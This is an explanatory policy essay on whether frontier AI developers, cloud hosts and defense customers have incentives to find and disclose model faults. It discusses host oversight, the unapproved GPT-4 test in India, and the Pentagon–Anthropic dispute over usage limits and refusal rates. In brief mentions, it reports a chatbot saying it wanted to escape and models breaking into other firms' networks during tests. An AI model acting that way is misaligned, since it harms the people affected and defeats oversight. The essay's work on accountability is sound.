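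Ownership also has a drawback. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner can't commit to interfering only when that improves matters, because its powers cover exactly the situations that nobody foresaw. A lab manager who expects a launch executive to overrule an awkward result has less reason to spend months designing a hard test. If a developer could commit to interfering only when it helped, it could buy a test lab, keep its manager and pay the manager from the lab's profits, and integration would never do harm.

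Coase also explained that common ownership stops working when a harm such as factory smoke affects so many people in so many trades that no single firm could manage all of them. The choice is then between government regulation and doing nothing, both of which have drawbacks. An AI firm that owns its data centers counts damage to them, but it counts damage to a hospital whose files leak only to the extent that the hospital can sue or take its business elsewhere. Even when the developer is a separate firm, prices can pass some of the harm back to it, as the access fees do in Tsoy's model.

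### Reading a firm's silence

In the analysis so far, a firm that keeps quiet about a fault loses nothing until someone discovers it. But in one line of economic theory the firm loses immediately, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in a box and can't lie about the number. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. So every seller does best to disclose the exact number, even when it is low.

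*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gets a similar result for a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing its regulator. The customer or regulator adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is very unfavorable. This works only if they can detect that information is missing.

If customers treated AI developers this way, the hypothetical integrated firm might behave differently, because it would immediately lose sales if it launched without test results. If those lost sales exceeded 50, it would report a fault it knew about, even if the chance of discovery were still 10 percent.

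But Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, while outsiders often don't know whether an AI firm ran a particular test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) takes from Dye's paper a case in which a manager may have no evidence, and one who has some can pretend to have none. Because nobody can prove that they have no evidence, managers who have it don't always disclose it.

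An untested model looks less suspicious when fewer firms test, because silence is then weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 30 of every 100 models have a serious fault and that every firm with a clean result publishes it. If all the firms test, the 70 with sound models publish and the 30 with faulty ones keep quiet, so silence proves a fault. If only half of them test, 35 publish clean results and 65 keep quiet. Of those 65, 30 have faulty models, so a silent firm has a 46 percent chance of having a faulty model. If only one firm in ten tests, that chance is 32 percent, barely above the original 30 percent.

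Real buyers may be even more trusting. Across six experiments, *Mind The (Information) Gap* found that consumers failed to distinguish deliberate gaps in product information from accidental ones. Even when they noticed that a marketer had deliberately left something out, they interpreted the omission generously. Procurement officers have more training and more at stake, but they can make the same mistake when a long system card omits one test.

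A practical response is to ask the firm for a dated list of every test it ran, planned or cancelled, including those with no clear result. The firm must then disclose what it left out, refuse to answer or lie. Refusing is easy to notice, and fraud law already covers lying. The list would still omit any test the firm never considered, so the person asking needs some idea of what a competent tester would have tried.

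Firms sometimes publish bad news voluntarily. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) attributes this to outsiders' uncertainty about a firm's disclosure costs, which the firm itself knows.

The way buyers interpret silence can also prevent a higher chance of discovery from making firms more honest. In Dye (2017), *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, the seller of an asset must pay damages if buyers later find that it withheld an estimate of the asset's value. When the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) discuss an explanation that other researchers call an insurance effect, in which investors worry less about silence because they expect compensation if something turns out to be wrong. They also describe a different setting in which greater liability encourages disclosure. The insurance effect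 depends on damages going to the buyer, so a fine paid to the government should not produce it.

### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out staff conscience. An engineer who thinks that people will get hurt may speak up whatever the firm stands to lose, which makes a hidden fault more likely to come out. But staff can't report a fault that nobody has found. If 3 of the 10 percentage points of discovery probability come from staff, the integrated firm's risk from never looking is 70 rather than 100, which makes not looking more attractive. Employees can restore some of that risk if the law also protects them when they report that managers refused to run a test.

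Reputation could encourage a firm to disclose a fault or to hide it. A firm caught hiding one may lose buyers' trust in all its later models, which makes L larger than the cost of one incident, but a firm with a reputation for safety also has more to lose by admitting a fault. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news. Grossman and Hart note that repeated dealings probably help companies whether they merge or stay separate, so reputation is not a clear argument for integration.

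The formula also treats the firm as one person, but in practice a particular executive decides. When L is 2,000, the firm as a whole should report. But suppose the launch head's bonus reflects the whole cost of delay and repair and only a quarter of any later loss and penalty, perhaps because she expects to have changed jobs by then. For her, reporting counts as a cost of 160 and hiding as a cost of about 53, so she gains by hiding the fault even though her employer loses. An auditor who has estimated the firm's incentives should therefore find out who can approve a launch and what that person's pay depends on.

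The last omission is harm too large for any firm to pay for. Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules don't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. This is because buyers know they will receive compensation, and the firm includes the expected harm in its prices. Under negligence law, where a careful firm pays nothing, disclosure rules still matter.

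Strict liability can make a firm count the full harm from a fault only if the firm has enough money to pay for it. A developer with $10 billion in assets treats a $50 billion disaster as a $10 billion loss. An integrated firm with $40 billion would count four times as much of the harm, which is an advantage of size. But the harm from a bad enough disaster would exceed any company's assets, and beyond that point further deaths and damage don't change the firm's calculation. A firm can therefore have good reason to find and fix ordinary faults but too little reason to search for catastrophic ones.

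## Examining the cloud host's incentives

A cloud host can measure how much computing power a frontier model uses and can switch the model off. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that governments regulate AI partly through hosts, much as they require banks to check their customers and airlines to keep passenger records. Few companies have enough machines for frontier AI, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator would deal with only a few firms. The proposal works best when the host has no stake in the model, but many hosts do have one because they built the model, own shares in its developer or sell a competing model.

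### What a host can see and do

Hosts protect the buildings, hardware and network, while customers look after their own software, passwords and staff. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary precautions on both sides would probably stop opportunistic attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but not persistent, well-funded experts.

After an accident, a host's usage records could help investigators trace a model to the company that trained it, even if that company kept poor records. A host can also check who its customers are. But a developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting the work among several hosts, unless the hosts all reported in the same way.

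Hosts routinely cut off a customer's whole account, but cutting off one model because it behaves dangerously is much harder, since the host would need to see the customer's code or data. A separate host would almost certainly miss the hypothetical e-mail fault, because a model that sends out confidential files uses about as much computing power as one that doesn't. The host would have a better chance of noticing an unreported training run or a model that was attacking other companies' networks.

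The host's relationship with the developer affects how well it is likely to do each job:

| Function | Host built the model | Host owns shares in the developer | Host competes with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Strong motive, since a theft is its own loss | Some motive, through its shares | Weaker motive, and a reason to look at the weights itself |
| Keep usage records | Holds the evidence about itself | Holds evidence that could lower the value of its shares | Holds evidence it might like to use |
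| Verify what the developer does | Full access, but no outsider checks | Access depends on the contract | Little access, since the developer has secrets to protect |
| Cut off service | Stops its own product | Loses rent and share value | Loses rent, but may win customers |

### A host serving its own model

In a firm such as Google or SpaceX, the host's engineers can get permission to see the model's code and data, so most of the technical limits disappear. They could confirm that a particular safety test ran, or switch off one faulty model while leaving the rest running. An integrated firm is therefore the kind of host most able to notice a fault, and its chief executive can stop the service.

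But the firm also bears the whole cost of stopping, and no outside company holds records to compare with its account. Heim and colleagues foresaw that a developer might try to escape the rules for hosts by calling its computing internal, and they would apply the rules to it anyway. That would close the loophole, but the firm would still be verifying itself, so a regulator would need the right to inspect its records directly.

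### A host with shares in the developer: the Deployment Safety Board

When the host has invested in the developer, either company can hold back a model, and both lose money from the delay. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make such decisions through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products.

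In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know about it.

Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of "the breach" in India by chance, when an employee asked if she knew about it as she left a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16* (2026). It is unclear how much Altman knew, since Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time. The directors had another reason to distrust what they heard about safety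 reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman told them the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

The Bing chatbot drew public attention in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Users in India had apparently run into its faults months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported. Semafor said Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test or what it learned there. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Digital Trends, but the two companies were by then selling the same technology and competing for some customers. Soon after the launch, Microsoft limited the number of replies per session.

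Microsoft went ahead with public testing without the joint board, which existed to decide when a model was ready for it. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That was a reasonable argument for testing with real users, since some faults appear only in public use.

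The companies' public answers were not much help. Madhyamam reports that a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, and that the company later confirmed they had. OpenAI responded to the newspaper's June 2024 story on insiders' warnings with a general statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, in which it said it was proud of its safety record and didn't mention India. Much of the inside story comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, but Microsoft has confirmed the central fact.

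Microsoft's summit paper said that the companies used the review process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. That sentence gave no indication that a version of GPT-4 had already reached the public without approval.

In late 2023, Microsoft still described the joint board as active. Both companies now appear on METR's list of firms with their own published safety policies, so a regulator should ask each whether the board still meets and which policy governs a shared model. It should also ask whether the servers will run a model that lacks a recorded approval, because in 2022 Microsoft had both the model and the machines, and its staff could skip the review.

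### A host serving a competitor

Anthropic turned to SpaceX because it was badly short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). SpaceX gave Anthropic the whole of the Colossus 1 data center, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and kept its own AI work at Colossus 2. Separate sites make it easier to keep SpaceX's AI engineers away from Anthropic's model. The contract has grown a great deal since May, so an auditor should check that the added capacity is also separate from SpaceX's AI work.

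A cloud host that competes with a developer has the least reason to cover up the developer's faults, but it is also unlikely to find them. SpaceX can see how heavily Anthropic uses the machines, but Anthropic has strong reasons to hide its code and data from a rival.

SpaceX may have some power to stop the service. After the deal, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company reserved the right to take back the machines if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

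In posts reported in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later gave a commercial reason for wanting the machines back, saying that SpaceX might need the capacity if computing became very scarce. He described a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. The October terms replaced that arrangement and rule out cancellation before early 2027. Only the contract would show whether they include an exception for harm to humanity. If they do, the exception should specify who decides and on what evidence. Otherwise, a host that wanted its machines back for its own model could claim it was acting for safety.

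If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it would lose billions of dollars a month in rent. That makes a cutoff on a pretext less likely, but it also gives SpaceX a reason to ignore a real fault. Anthropic would lose capacity it could not quickly replace, and SpaceX's own model might gain some of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic has itself cut off competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew its models from a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy, then from OpenAI and later from xAI. OpenAI had been using Anthropic's models partly to compare their safety with that of its own. These cases involved access to models rather than to data centers. Although Brookings argues that such cutoffs may do little damage while customers can switch to equally good models, a developer that needs 220,000 chips has fewer alternatives.

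### When a host acted against a customer

Hosts sometimes cut off large customers. In August 2025, The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft began a review and on September 25 announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

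In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the company's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, e-mails and other business records, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A host can evidently learn a lot without breaking its promise of privacy.

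But Microsoft did this review only after journalists published the story. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company was already under pressure from an Associated Press investigation in February and from protests over which a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab.

The cutoff came 50 days after the Guardian article. According to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands by then, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. A developer with a dangerous model could also try to switch cloud hosts, although it would struggle to find enough spare machines.

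Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups pressed Microsoft to suspend more of its work for the Israeli government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises and got no substantive answer. Microsoft's decision was also easier than many a host might face over a frontier model. Microsoft risked losing a customer's business, but it had not built the product at fault and owned no shares in the customer.

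### What a host must report

Most frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53, place duties on the developer. Under SB 53, a company that only hosts the model may report an incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to. An integrated firm must report because it is also a developer. A lawyer would have to say whether a fault known only to the firm's hosting subsidiary counts as one the developer has discovered.

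In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 called for rules requiring cloud hosts to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these rules to American customers. Even with that extension, the rules would have covered training runs rather than faults. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Cloud hosts already have reporting duties on other subjects. Heim and colleagues mention laws on child sexual abuse material and an EU rule that makes larger data centers report their energy use. EU data protection law also requires a host to tell its customer about a leak of personal data. None of these laws would require a host to tell a regulator that a model had behaved dangerously. Heim and colleagues' survey dates from March 2024, so an auditor should check for newer rules. A large customer can also write a reporting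 duty into its own contract.

### What to ask a host

| Question | Documents that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who can suspend one model or one developer, and who else must agree? | Suspension and termination clauses in the hosting contract; emergency procedures |
| Has the host ever slowed, refused or cut off a frontier developer? | Dated log of such actions, with reasons |
| Which staff can reach the developer's weights or data, and do any of them work on a competing model? | Access logs; outside security audits |
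| Did every model version go through the required review before it reached users? | Server deployment log; minutes of the review board |
| Whom does the host tell when it sees a fault, and how soon? | Incident clauses in the contract; past incident reports |
| How long does it keep usage records, and can a regulator see them? | Retention policy; the records of one large training run |
| What would it lose if the service stopped for a month? | Rent and revenue-sharing terms; share holdings |

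A company's published safety policy sets out how it will test and protect its own models. If a host cites its policy in answer to some of these questions, the auditor should ask whether the policy also covers models that the host runs for other developers.

The deployment log deserves particular attention because engineers create it routinely as they run the servers. If someone outside the Bing team had compared it with the joint board's minutes in 2022, they would have found a model in use in India with no recorded approval.

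## Examining what defense contracts reward

A cloud host can switch off a developer's model, but a military customer can threaten the rest of the developer's business. The Pentagon did this in 2026 after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the use of its models. That dispute is the best evidence so far of what the US military rewards and punishes in an AI supplier. It grew out of agreements the Pentagon had signed the previous summer.

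### What four developers agreed to in 2025

The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out. Each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for tasks ranging from logistics to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

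Under the agreements, the Pentagon can give the developers test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers report on how their models perform, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. This exchange should improve testing, because a developer that knows what a model will do in the field can test it on that work. It also makes the developer an adviser on how much AI its own customer should use. Procurement rules on organizational conflicts of interest exist to handle this kind of problem.

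The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting" sessions, in which the developers predict the dangers of their own future models. The stated reason is that the developers are skilled at this and have a clear view of what is coming, so they can help the Pentagon avoid a "strategic surprise". This is a serious argument, because hardly anyone outside the company has used a model months before its release.

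Heidy Khlaaf, who called such self-reporting a conflict of interest, told The Intercept that the developers' forecasts so far contain little evidence and dwell on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. A company that warns of an arms race also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy its next model. Khlaaf would rely on independent assessments rather than the developers' forecasts. She also questioned whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to help design guardrails. However, the public knows about those break-ins because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them.

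The Pentagon could ask developers to forecast how their models will behave, then check the forecasts. If a developer predicted how often its next model would obey instructions hidden in a document, military testers could measure the rate a few months later and see whether the developer tends to guess low. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the added deliverables is a check of this kind.

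### The request for fewer refusals

AI models decline some requests, either because their developers trained them to or because a filter blocks the request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2026) reports that one of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement labeled P00003, called for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government appear to agree to an expanded P00003.

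OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to the clause. OpenAI's spokesperson said the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

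According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals and OpenAI said no. An auditor with access to the signed agreement could quickly answer the remaining questions.

The request has an innocent explanation, since a model that refuses routine military or medical work is a poor product. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

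A low refusal rate is a bad target because it counts every refusal as a failure. Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests, of which a careful officer would want the model to decline 50. One model declines 45 of those and 25 harmless ones, a refusal rate of 7 percent. Another declines only 10 of the 50 and nothing else, a rate of 1 percent. The second model looks much better on the Pentagon's measure, yet it carries out 40 requests that it should have declined, compared with 5 for the first. A contract that set separate limits for the two kinds of error would reward a developer for reducing both.

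### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon got its own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Judge Rita Lin reviewed e-mails and internal memos from both sides. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

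In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits were partly about safety faults. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, the company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

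On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

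Anthropic refused. Before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation on X, adding that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

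### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military fights. The legal limits apply whatever the contract says. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The Pentagon also has a practical argument. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is what they proposed, an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason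 to object.

Michael's memo went further and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government dropped that claim in court, where Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. But cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before use, and the government did not explain why those tests would miss tampering.

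### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which disagreed.

| Law | Court | Ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks to national security systems | Federal district court, Northern District of California | August 27, 2026: unlawful | Still in effect on September 25 |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13; request pending on November 20 |

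Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read these words as not requiring bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant hostile acts carried out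 by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being ready to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern.

Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November.

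### The price of refusal

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the designation and the related orders would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done Anthropic even more harm. According to Martin, the Pentagon signed its classified-network agreements in May 2026 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that builds open-source AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are also Anthropic's biggest suppliers of computing power. If they had strictly obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power.

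Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said military contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it as a tool to write software for national security systems. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban.

Anthropic got through the year well. A temporary court order blocked the first designation and the wider ban from the spring onward, and the company sold shares to the public in November. But the court could not make the Pentagon remain a customer, and Anthropic lost the classified work. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of that work had moved to other suppliers' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon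 had stopped using Claude altogether by October 5, somewhat later than planned because so many systems contained it, according to a BBC report relayed in Korean by *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

The evidence is mixed on which part of Anthropic's conduct drew the penalty, which other contractors would want to know. Michael's memo listed the terms of service, the "hostile" use of the press and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Suppliers also find faults by asking how their products performed in the field, so it matters for safety that the Pentagon counted the question against Anthropic.

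The limits may not have triggered the penalty. OpenAI suffered none, though it says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement as "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI.

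A cautious contractor would probably conclude that it can warn the Pentagon about a fault in private, but that attaching conditions or going to the press would hurt its business. If it acts on that conclusion, the Pentagon still learns about faults but the public doesn't, and the contractor gives up its power to withhold a model it considers unsafe for a task.

An integrated firm has more to lose than Anthropic did. SpaceX gets roughly a fifth of its revenue from the US government, much of it unrelated to AI, and an executive who refused a term in an AI contract would have to consider the risk to all of that government revenue. The risk is part of the firm's delay cost, even if nobody at the Pentagon ever makes a threat.

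The Pentagon's remedy will also change suppliers' incentives. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and now wants several, partly because the leading model changes so often. Using several is sensible and makes it easier for the military to drop a model that turns out to have a fault, but it also weakens each supplier's bargaining position. The government kept discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities, even after the designation, but a supplier with an ordinary model could not count on that.

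### Who learns of a fault on a classified network

Secrecy means fewer people can discover a fault. Independent researchers can't test a model on a classified network, and an engineer who tells a newspaper about a classified failure risks prosecution. In the invented case of the integrated firm, cutting the chance of discovery from 10 to 5 percent would lower the expected cost of hiding the fault from $110 million to $55 million, while reporting it would still cost $160 million.

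The developer may not know about the fault either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see what the military types into Claude. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but the scores don't go to Anthropic. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he didn't know. If Claude had made an error that day, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the Pentagon.

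The military's own testing makes up for some of this. For each new Claude model, military testers and the cloud providers gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the tests. For the faults they cover, these tests are a better check than anything the public gets. But fixing a fault takes longer, because Anthropic would have to train a replacement model and submit it to the same tests.

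A model fault found on a classified network may also affect civilians. Suppose army testers discovered that a model e-mails confidential files to strangers. The public version might well do the same, but the army could classify the finding. A supply agreement should therefore include a way to pass on a description of the fault without the military details.

### What AI laws leave out

The laws on frontier AI do little to offset this secrecy. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone publication if it sent the report to an Under Secretary of Commerce by the time it delivered the model. The postponement would end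 when the developer first supplied the model to someone without such obligations, which might never happen for a model built only for the military.

The postponement is reasonable because a public report could reveal a weapon system's weaknesses to an enemy. The government would still receive the report, though the Under Secretary would belong to the same administration as the customer.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". California's SB 53 has a similar exclusion. If a model contributed to mass deaths in a lawful military operation, the developer could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk, so it had no duty to assess or report it. Developers would still have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, because the bill lists these as separate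 incidents without that exclusion. They could redact published documents for national security, but they would have to justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full text.

Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, points out that the EU AI Act excludes defense. The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a company that sells its model to both the military and European businesses must still follow the law for the civilian use.

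### Older laws that reward telling the customer

Older government contracting laws give suppliers reasons to disclose faults, but they were written with invoices and hardware in mind. They also apply unevenly to prototype agreements, which are largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules.

The False Claims Act has the widest reach. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, which gives employees a strong reason to report false claims. In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million to settle a whistleblower's suit alleging that it knowingly sold public agencies video surveillance software with security flaws.

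Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so avoiding further tests may not protect a firm. Suppose the hypothetical firm saw its model leak files in 6 of 400 trials, ordered no more tests and told the army it knew of no serious fault. A court could treat that as reckless, even though nobody had confirmed the fault.

The Act also covers prototype agreements, because it applies to requests for government money whether or not they are made under a contract. But a supplier violates it only if something in the claim is false or misleading. If the agreement is for a working demonstration and contains no promises about safety, a supplier can keep quiet about a fault without making a false claim. A procurement officer can close that gap by requiring the supplier to submit a signed statement with each invoice, listing the tests it ran and the faults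 it found.

The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim despite actually knowing about a violation, this is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. A supplier that tells the army about a fault and gets paid anyway is therefore much safer legally than one that says nothing.

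The procurement rules contain a more direct duty to disclose. Under a standard clause in larger contracts, a contractor must tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has credible evidence of certain crimes connected with the contract, such as fraud or bribery, or of a violation of the False Claims Act. The clause doesn't cover safety faults as such, so a dangerous model triggers it only if someone has lied about the model to get paid. It also doesn't apply to a prototype agreement unless the parties write it in. It may bind a developer as a subcontractor if the developer supplies its model through an ordinary defense contractor, as Anthropic did.

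The last of these rules comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter copilot drowned after a crash at sea. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

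1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court added the third condition to counter the incentive at issue here. A manufacturer would otherwise gain by keeping quiet about a danger, since a warning might disrupt the contract and silence would create no liability. Under the condition, a contractor that hides a danger loses its protection.

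The condition covers only dangers the contractor actually knows about, so, unlike the False Claims Act, it does not discourage a firm from avoiding a test.

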